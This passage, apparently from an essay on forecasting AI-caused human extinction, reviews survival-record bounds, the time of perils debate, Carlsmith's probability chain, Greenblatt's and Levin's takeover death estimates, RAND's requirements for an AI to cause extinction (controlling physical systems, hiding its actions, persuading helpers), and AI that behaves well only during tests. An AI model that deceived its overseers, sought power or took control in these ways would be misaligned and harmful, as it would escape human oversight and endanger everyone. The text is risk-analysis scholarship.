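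Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the limits against other records, including how long mammal species and extinct human relatives lasted, and found them consistent. Large volcanic eruptions can happen more often than the limits without contradicting them, because they needn't threaten the species. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, far more often than once in 87,000 years. The most severe eruption in two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

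A more philosophical objection is that only survivors can look back at their record. If intelligent observers take 200,000 years to develop, every species that studies its past will find at least that much survival, whether its world was safe or it was extremely lucky. The record would therefore not be evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own history, and tried several models of when that step occurs. In the simplest model, the step has the same probability of occurring every year. Even if that probability is extremely low, the 1 in 14,000 limit loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 limit to about 1 in 53,000. Over ten thousand years, the maximum risk rises from about 50% to 56% under the first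 limit and from 11% to 17% under the second.

The effect is small because species that survive long enough to develop science in dangerous worlds tend to be young when they do. Suppose extinction typically comes after a thousand years and developing science typically takes a million. Hardly any species would develop science, and those that did would have taken only about a thousand years on average, so they would have a short history, unlike humans.

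The objection succeeds only if the step can't happen early. In the extreme case, science always takes exactly the same time to develop, and surviving for that long gives no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, since biological and cultural change always involves some chance. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If some communities developed these so early, science must also have had a real chance of starting earlier than it did.

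None of this limits the risk from AI, because the argument works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, and superintelligent AI did not exist during those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how quickly a new technology can push the risk above their limits. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. At those odds, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their highest limit.

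By the ten-times standard, the 81 years since the first atomic bombs make it unlikely that nuclear weapons carry an extinction risk of more than about 3% a year. The four years since the launch of ChatGPT rule out only risks above about 44% a year, and that limit applies only to the AI systems of those years, which are not the ones most people worry about.

### Is the risk high now and lower later?

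The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power. Toby Ord takes up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. *Charting the precipice*, a report from the research group Rethink Priorities, describes the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through this period.

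If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century instead of falling, humanity would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting ten thousand years.

The philosopher David Thorstad noticed that this creates a problem for people who want to make preventing extinction a priority, because they usually argue that a catastrophe this century would deprive humanity of an immensely long future. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses a simple model in which every century carries the same risk r, so humanity can expect (1 − r)/r further centuries. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and saving those is worth much less than saving millions of years.

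If the risk is constant, making one century safe also does little to reduce the long-run risk. At 1% a century, the chance of extinction within ten thousand years is 63.4%, and removing this century's risk altogether lowers it only to 63.0%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) says that people who value efforts to reduce existential risk often make the mistake of focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period.

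Later, in Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he broke the hypothesis into four claims, in the strong form that the highest estimates of the value of preventing extinction often need:

- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will drop quickly within a few centuries.
- The risk per century will drop by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

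The ten-thousand-year question needs much less than this. The table assumes a 20% risk per century during the time of perils. It shows the chance of extinction within ten thousand years for different lengths of that period and different levels of risk afterwards. Like Thorstad's model, it treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, and it includes all causes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
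|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 68% | 89% |

Once the later risk is down to 0.1% a century, a further tenfold drop hardly changes the answer, so the enormous fall in Thorstad's list is unnecessary here. The length of the dangerous period matters more. In Thorstad's example, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day will probably survive a weekend but almost certainly won't survive a year.

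**Why the risk might fall.** In his papers, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the risk is high now, though he doubts it elsewhere. His main objection is to the claim that it will fall. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will be even more powerful, so their reasoning seems to imply that the risk will rise. To expect it to fall, they need some reason to think people will get better at managing it.

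Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who still has to acquire prudence, patience and a sense of unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. He also tries to estimate how much unity could help. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, and a world government would answer to only twenty times as many people as a country with 5%. He concludes that it would have at most twenty times as much reason as such a country to prevent extinction. A twentyfold drop in risk is far smaller than a ten-thousand-fold drop, but it would take the risk from 20% to 1% a century, which is about what Clara needs.

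Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on safety, because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. In his model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety goods. If society divides its resources between the two in the best way, risk can rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero.

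Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but has two main doubts. The first is that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas rogue AI and engineered diseases come from technology. This problem seems fixable, since a rich society could have the same reasons to spend more on safety even if every new technology raised the risk directly. His second doubt, that countries do not divide their resources in the best way, is harder to answer. Each would prefer the others to pay for global safety, elections come every few years, and by the pessimists' own account the world has spent far too little so far. Some safety technology is also dangerous, since a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it.

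**Settling other planets.** People on other planets might survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" could defeat an AI able to take over the Earth. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but he expects that establishing them would take many millennia. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting two thousand years.

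Settlements reduce the risk of extinction less if they tend to fail together. Suppose an AI attack has a 50% chance of destroying any one settlement. If ten settlements face this risk independently, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%. If whatever lets the AI destroy one also lets it destroy the rest, the chance is still 50%. Ord thinks the danger from misaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets. Rendall disagrees in an earlier post, *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He argues that some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else and might refuse all contact, so a hostile AI could not reach them by radio. Only a few such groups would have to survive for humanity to avoid extinction.

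One commenter on the post broadly agreed with Rendall, because a larger and more widely spread population is harder to kill. Another pointed out that an AI could send a killer probe more easily than people could send a colony, that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that settlements on hostile planets would be easier to destroy than cities on Earth. An AI that wanted every available resource would have the same motive to attack people on Pluto as people on a remote island. A third argued that more settlements would mean more places where somebody could build something that kills everyone. Rendall's case is more persuasive for settlements light years apart than for settlements within the solar system, but the more distant ones would take longest to build.

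**Safe AI as protection.** Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence could put civilisation under one decision-maker able to manage every other risk. Thorstad's working paper and its later version, *High risk, low reward*, both set aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, and Rendall thinks this omission leaves a large gap in Thorstad's argument. Rendall gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, will secure humanity's long-term survival, but when a reader asked why he had not said 0.5% or 50%, he called the figure "just my subjective judgement".

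Protection against other dangers would not lower the answer to the ten-thousand-year question, because that question counts only extinction caused by AI. It could even raise the answer. Suppose AI carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and all other causes together carry 1 in 10,000. Some other cause will then often kill everyone before AI can. Writing a for the AI rate and b for the rest, the chance that AI causes the extinction within T years is

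P = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)T))

which comes to 6% over ten thousand years, out of a total extinction risk of 67%. If a safe AI removes all the other risks and leaves the risk from AI unchanged, the total falls to 9.5%, but all of it now comes from AI. To lower the answer, a safe AI would have to stop people and machines from building dangerous AI, and keep doing so for thousands of years.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the time of perils hypothesis needn't be probable to matter, because even a 1% chance of a vast future makes the expected value of protecting it very high. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He replies that anyone can invent a story with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for ages, and that most such stories deserve a tiny probability because they can't all be true. He sees no obvious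 reason to give his four claims together a probability near 1%, or even near 1 in 100,000.

In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default and demanding extensive argument only from people who disagree. He finds it at least as strange to be sure that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years, or that superintelligent AI could not make the world much safer. He has a point over ten thousand years, because a 20% risk that continues unchanged for a hundred centuries is also a strong claim about the far future. The failure of particular arguments that the risk will fall is not evidence that it will stay constant.

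But his argument about expected value doesn't carry over to a forecast. Suppose someone believes that the risk is 20% a century, and that it will either stay there or fall to 0.1% a century when the time of perils ends after two centuries. If they are 1% confident that it will fall, they should put the probability of extinction within ten thousand years at 99.4%. They would have to be 86% confident to bring that probability down to 50%.

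## Arguments used to estimate the risk over the next thirty years

The calculations so far started from an assumed level of risk. To estimate that level for AI, forecasters mostly either break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, or look for similar past events and count how often they ended badly.

For the thirty-year question, the shortest useful list has three steps. Somebody has to build AI powerful enough to be dangerous, the AI has to take over, and everyone has to die before October 2056. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the forecaster multiplies them:

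P(extinction by 2056) = P(powerful AI in time) × P(takeover, given powerful AI) × P(everyone dies in time, given takeover)

The product covers only extinction that follows a takeover. Terrorists and governments could also use obedient AI to kill everyone, and a forecaster has to estimate that risk separately and add it.

People disagree by decades about when the first step, AI that can do nearly all human work, will happen. Some expect it within a few years, and others around the middle of the century. Both dates fall within the thirty years, so the disagreement is mainly about how much time would remain afterwards. Someone who gives powerful AI an even chance of arriving by 2050 might put its chance of arriving by 2056 at 60%, but some of those arrivals would leave only a few years for AI to take over and kill eight billion people. Someone who gives it an even chance by 2032 might put the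 chance of arrival by 2056 at 90%, and most of those cases would leave decades.

### Joseph Carlsmith's chain

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential early version of such a chain in 2021. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The blog post *AI Probability Trees* lists his figures for the first four steps. The table combines the last two steps into one figure, calculated from those four and his total of about 5%.

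| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands the world and outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that only seem safe | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems do $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently, and this is an existential catastrophe | About 37% |
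| All of these | About 5% |

The third step requires only that unsafe AI be easier to make than safe AI and look good enough to sell, not that safe AI be impossible. The fourth and fifth steps show that Carlsmith expected humanity to recover from most of the trillion-dollar disasters.

He raised the total to more than 10% about a year later, and according to *AI Probability Trees* he no longer fully endorses the individual figures. Even in the original report, he treated 5% as imprecise. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

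The number of steps can bias the result. Someone who gives 80% to anything that sounds likely will reach 33% after five steps and 11% after ten, even if the ten steps are just the original five, each split in two. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. This matters because such a system could behave well only during its tests.

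Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI will disempower humanity by 2070, fourteen years after the October 2056 deadline. People might survive disempowerment. If it killed everyone in one case out of four, his original estimate would imply a 1.3% chance of extinction by 2070, and his revised estimate would imply more than 2.5%.

### How many people would an AI takeover kill?

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also estimates a one in four chance that a takeover leads to extinction. He thinks AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, most likely as a by-product of building up industry. His estimate therefore depends on whether they would have a reason to keep people alive.

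Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually use. An AI that cared about people very slightly might therefore spare them, though it might keep them in a shelter on a ruined planet. He estimates a chance of about 85% that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people. That motive could come from its training, or from a bargain with someone else who cares about humans, such as an alien civilisation that the AI expects to meet.

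A slight motive to spare people might not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, AI systems racing against each other might be unable to wait, and an AI might never act on such a small priority. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a failure at about 20%, so the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is 85% × 80%, or 68%. After allowing for AI systems that care about people a lot and for ones that don't want rapid expansion, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

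| How a takeover leads to extinction | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, for example because the AI wants to remove resistance | 5%, if the expansion does not |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |

These add up to slightly less than his 25% because he was rounding. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He expects a takeover to kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time.

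The answer depends most on the 85% chance that AI systems would care at least a little about people. A commenter under the Redwood Research notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put this chance at no more than 10% to 15%. The commenter argued that if engineers could make an AI really care about people, they would probably have prevented the takeover. At 12.5%, the midpoint of the commenter's range, the chance that a slight motive saves humanity falls from 68% to 10%, and extinction probably becomes the more likely result of a takeover.

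John Clark Levin expects a much sharper split than Greenblatt does between outcomes with almost no deaths and outcomes with almost no survivors. He argues that people would not wait passively while machines boiled the oceans. They would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals or an army collapses and leaves civilians exposed to a massacre. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

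He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. When current AI systems have defied people, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might not spare anyone even if doing so took few resources.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
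| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

Greenblatt's 25% is conditional on a takeover and Levin's 29% is not, so the two figures are less similar than they look. Levin says a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That fits his other figures if the 63% includes all futures without a takeover, in which case 78% of takeovers (29 of every 37) would lead to extinction or near-extinction.

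The airliner comparison is the weakest part of his case, because passengers are all in one plane, while humanity is spread over a planet. His argument about resistance is better, but it applies mainly to an AI that people could still hurt. If an AI were so far ahead that people couldn't threaten it, their resistance would give it little reason to exterminate anyone.

### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

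In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI would be able to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by working out how AI might use three dangers that people often regard as existential. They counted a scenario as extinction only if everyone died, not if civilisation merely collapsed.

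| Danger | Could AI use it to kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People live in too many places, and the world has too few weapons to reach them all or ruin all the farmland |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate manipulation | Not by speeding up ordinary warming, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | It would take a very large industrial effort that international monitors failed to notice |

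The large human population makes extinction harder to cause by any method. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team also concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. According to Scientific American, Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible, since someone could plausibly build an AI able to do all four, perhaps without meaning to.

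The RAND study did not estimate how likely an AI is to try to cause human extinction, so it gives no probability of extinction. Critics also object that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three in the study, which were chosen by people far less capable than it would be. They are right, but the objection is hard to quantify because no one can estimate the success rate of an unknown method.

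A more useful criticism is that an AI could take power first and kill people later. Taking power may require few deaths. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people. Once securely in control, an AI would no longer have to hide and could take as long as it liked to reach the last isolated communities. The obstacles RAND describes are therefore much weaker evidence against extinction within ten thousand years. They are weakened less for the thirty-year question, because an AI that took over in 2050 would have only six years left to kill everyone.

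Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident, but those scenarios did not include the industrial expansion that makes up most of Greenblatt's estimate. AI systems expanding their industry could cause extinction without having it as a goal, and by then they would already control the physical systems. A forecaster who has used RAND's four requirements to lower the probability of a takeover should therefore not use all of them again to lower the probability that the takeover kills everyone.

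### Two thirty-year estimates

The table shows two chains in full. The 25% is Greenblatt's figure. The 75% is slightly below the 78% that Levin's figures imply, to allow for the survivors in zoos. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Step | Lower chain | Higher chain |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives before October 2056 | 60% | 90% |
| It takes over before that date | 10% | 35% |
| The takeover eventually kills everyone | 25% | 75% |
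| The last person dies before that date | 60% | 90% |
| Extinction within thirty years, after a takeover | 0.9% | 21% |

The results differ by a factor of 24, although no single step differs by more than a factor of 3.5. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

The fourth row is necessary because Greenblatt counts deaths up to 300 years after the takeover. If AI took over in 2046 and extinction were equally likely in each of the next 300 years, only about 3% of the extinctions would come before the deadline, and the lower chain would fall from 0.9% to 0.05%. Greenblatt's reasoning suggests that most of the deaths would come much sooner, because he imagines an expansion so fast that a month's delay matters. But a few survivors in a remote place might live for decades.

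For someone who can't decide between the two columns, averaging the results gives 11%, while averaging the inputs and then multiplying gives only 6%. Averaging the results is better if each step makes the others more likely, which is probably the case. If AI arrives early and improves quickly, people have less time to make it safe, so a forecaster who learns that AI arrived in 2029 should probably also raise their estimate of a takeover.

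### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the problem round. Instead of asking what has to happen for AI to destroy humanity, these three philosophers ask what could save it. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
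- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. The paper compares this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives if any of them lands heads. Each percentage below is the chance that a story comes true if the ones to its left have failed.

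| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's estimate of humanity's chance of survival, 99.99%, is about three times the pessimist's, 34%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction.

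This calculation works the same way arithmetically as Carlsmith's, since both multiply the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong. A sceptic can answer Carlsmith by finding one step that sounds far-fetched, but this argument requires them to say what will save humanity and how confident they are in it. For example, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus will happen needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if neither does, to keep the chance of destruction down to 5%.

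That confidence is hard to defend if the difficulties described in the paper are real. Companies are putting huge amounts of money and talent into making AI more powerful, and every country has a reason to keep developing it while others pause. Powerful AI may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more capable. But the list of safeguards may be incomplete. If a fifth safeguard had a 30% chance of working after the other four failed, every figure in the last column would fall by 30%.

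Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction, so the last column doesn't give the probability of extinction within thirty years. Both plateaus are much more plausible over a shorter period. A ban that lasts until 2056 might need only one frightening accident and a few stubborn governments, while one that lasts for thousands of years must suit every major power in every generation. Cappelen and colleagues also think that some technical doubts, such as whether AI companies will run out of training data, may matter more over decades than over millennia.

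The same person might therefore give the four safeguards 40%, 30%, 50% and 70% chances of working in the period to 2056, and 10%, 5%, 50% and 10% over the next few thousand years. The chance of destruction would be 6% over the shorter period and 38% over the longer one, even though the estimate for alignment stays at 50%.

**When safeguards fail together.** The moderate optimist's 6.25% is correct only if 50% really is each safeguard's chance after the others have failed. People find this hard to keep in mind, and often estimate each safeguard separately. Suppose international rivalry weakens all four. If rivalry is intense, each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing, and if it is mild, each has a 20% chance. With intense and mild rivalry equally likely, each safeguard considered alone fails half the time. But the chance that all four fail is

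½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21%

which is more than three times the moderate optimist's figure. The failure of one safeguard is evidence that rivalry is intense, so the next one becomes more likely to fail. The chances of failure rise from 50% for the first safeguard to 68%, 76% and 79% for the others.

One safeguard can also make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no catastrophe, governments don't ban further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Governments might have banned the research in time if the city had been destroyed.

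Listing separate routes to extinction tends to raise the estimate, while listing more steps along one route tends to lower it, because humanity has to avoid every route. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of 9.6%, and ten give 18%. Carlsmith's chain covers only one route, AI that seeks power for itself, so the total risk could be higher than its result. Someone could get a low answer by dividing one route into many steps, or a high answer by dividing the danger into many routes, without misstating any single probability.

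### Estimates from past cases

Many good forecasters start with how often something has happened before, then adjust for what is different this time. With AI, it is hard to decide which past cases to count. Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. The table gives his averages for a fifty-year period.

| Past cases | Average chance of extinction | Why the comparison may mislead |
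|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | An asteroid can't plan |
| Animals that met a newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | Hunting and disease killed many of them, and none of them designed the newcomer |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | None of them has caused human extinction |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | It takes a leap to get from known accidents to eight billion deaths |
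| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | A faulty car doesn't have goals |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. For example, the ordinary average across the classes is about 4%, but the geometric average, which very small numbers pull down much more, is about 0.03%.

The figure for inventions is above zero because he started with an assumption equivalent to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the historical record. The result depends heavily on how many inventions one thinks looked dangerous at the time. If ten did and none caused extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%. If eighty did, it is 0.6%.

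An estimate based on animal extinctions can depend heavily on which species are compared with AI. About half of all species of megafauna, such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only comparison, the starting estimate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and the other seven don't seem to have driven anything extinct. Dividing the 50% among all eight lowers the estimate to about 6%, and dividing it among the roughly 450 species of primate lowers it to about 0.1%. Choosing between these estimates is hard without first deciding whether superhuman AI would be more like the first humans or more like a typical new primate species.

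In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the chance of such an event at about 2% a year. In his data, a disaster ten times as deadly is roughly a tenth as frequent, so the chance of one that kills 10% of humanity is about 0.2% a year, or 6% over thirty years.

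Extending the same pattern to the death of everyone would give a probability of 0.6% over thirty years from all causes. But no recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone, and the pattern could easily break down before deaths reached that scale. For example, a famine eases when there are fewer people to feed, and a disease stops spreading when too few people are left to infect.

Steinhardt points out that many technologies have appeared over the centuries without causing a disaster on this scale, so being a new technology doesn't by itself put AI's risk far above the historical rate. He looks instead for properties that AI shares with past causes of disaster. He argues that AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, as diseases and invasive species do, and that groups of AI systems may coordinate and seek power, as armies do.

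His work on animals also suggests when the danger might become serious. Predators seldom wipe out their prey, because they starve when the prey becomes rare. Humans were an exception because they could hunt one animal almost to extinction and then eat something else. AI systems still depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips. If the comparison holds, human extinction becomes much more likely once machines can do that work themselves. That ability is also one of RAND's four requirements.

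Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts this but thinks the exercise is still informative, because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. By his figures, people who think mainly about what humans did to other animals should worry most, but even they would not usually start above 50% and would need other arguments to go higher.

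### One in ten million, and the chance that the model is wrong

The lowest estimate in this literature also starts from animals. Vasco Grilo, the forum commenter who guessed that the risk of human extinction over ten years is about 1 in 10 million, started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade. He divided that by a hundred because mammal species usually die out through competition with other species or changes in climate, and he thinks humans, who live almost everywhere, are far less vulnerable to either.

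If the risk stayed the same, his guess would imply a risk of about 1 in 3 million over thirty years and 1 in 10,000 over ten thousand years. Those figures are for all causes, so the risk from AI could only be lower. But no mammal in the record built a machine more intelligent than itself, so the record, like humanity's 200,000 years of survival, is good evidence about natural dangers but very poor evidence about new ones.

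Grilo also argues from the sizes of past disasters. Deaths in wars roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which a tenfold increase in size always reduces the frequency by the same factor. In the data he uses, a war ten times as deadly is about a fortieth as likely, a much steeper fall than in Steinhardt's list. He applied this to someone whose estimates implied a 6% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. By the same ratio, disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would have a 239% chance, which is impossible.

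The other person replied that superintelligent AI would kill either everybody or nobody, so the size of past wars is irrelevant to the risk. On that view, if the chance of extinction is 6%, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity could be only slightly higher. This is close to Levin's position, and it is reasonable because a war usually ends when one side gives up, whereas an AI that kills people to remove a threat, or because it doesn't care about them, has no obvious reason to stop at 10%.

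Grilo used a power law to calculate a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100. One critic objected that even someone 99% confident in that model should get most of their probability of extinction from the 1% chance that the model is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of this objection. A calculation yields the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

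P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

The theory behind an estimate may be wrong, or someone may apply it badly in the model or make an arithmetic mistake. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

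An error in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. This possibility matters for less extreme estimates, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. If an argument gives a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk would then be 5%, the overall estimate should be about 90%. An estimate of 10% changes little if the chance of a flaw is small.

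Grilo replied that his power law probably overestimates the chance of extinction. Under it, a rise from 8 billion to 16 billion deaths is as likely as a rise from 4 billion to 8 billion, even though a disaster can't kill more people than exist. A realistic curve has to drop to zero at the total population, so he expects it to fall faster than a power law for the largest disasters.

Grilo may be right about the curve, but his reply corrects the model without addressing the objection that AI might not behave like wars or epidemics at all. He says he would greatly raise his estimate if AI caused a catastrophe that killed a million people in a year, or if someone produced a quantitative model showing a high risk, with inputs based on real data. The first kind of evidence might never appear if AI kills either everyone or no one, without a smaller disaster first.

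The formula doesn't give the risk if the model is wrong, and a critic can't simply assume a high one. But that risk needn't be very large to greatly increase Grilo's estimate. If he gave a 1% probability to the view that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2056, his thirty-year estimate would rise from 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 2,000. To keep it below 1 in a million, he would have to give that view a probability of less than about 1 in 70,000.

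## What surveys, tournaments and bond markets say about the coming decades

Carlsmith, Greenblatt and Grilo explained how they reached their numbers, but most people with an opinion on the question have never written out an argument. Researchers have therefore asked groups of them for their estimates. Most of these surveys ask about 2100 or the next hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is more useful for the thirty-year question because it also asked about 2050.

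### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI, which is more than the 80 Hadshar lists. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy.

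Ezra Karger, who led the project, described its four stages to 80,000 Hours. Forecasters first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had written and could revise once more. The participants wrote more than five million words of explanation in total.

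Rewarding accuracy was difficult because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the most accurate predictions of others' answers got the highest scores. The organisers also gave cash prizes to the people whose teammates found their comments most useful.

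Reciprocal scoring works if careful people tend to move towards the truth, because a forecaster's best guess about others' answers is then also a good guess about the world. But it also rewards people for knowing their colleagues. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and Hadshar attributes their lead to better predictions of other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their lead may come from knowing how the others think.

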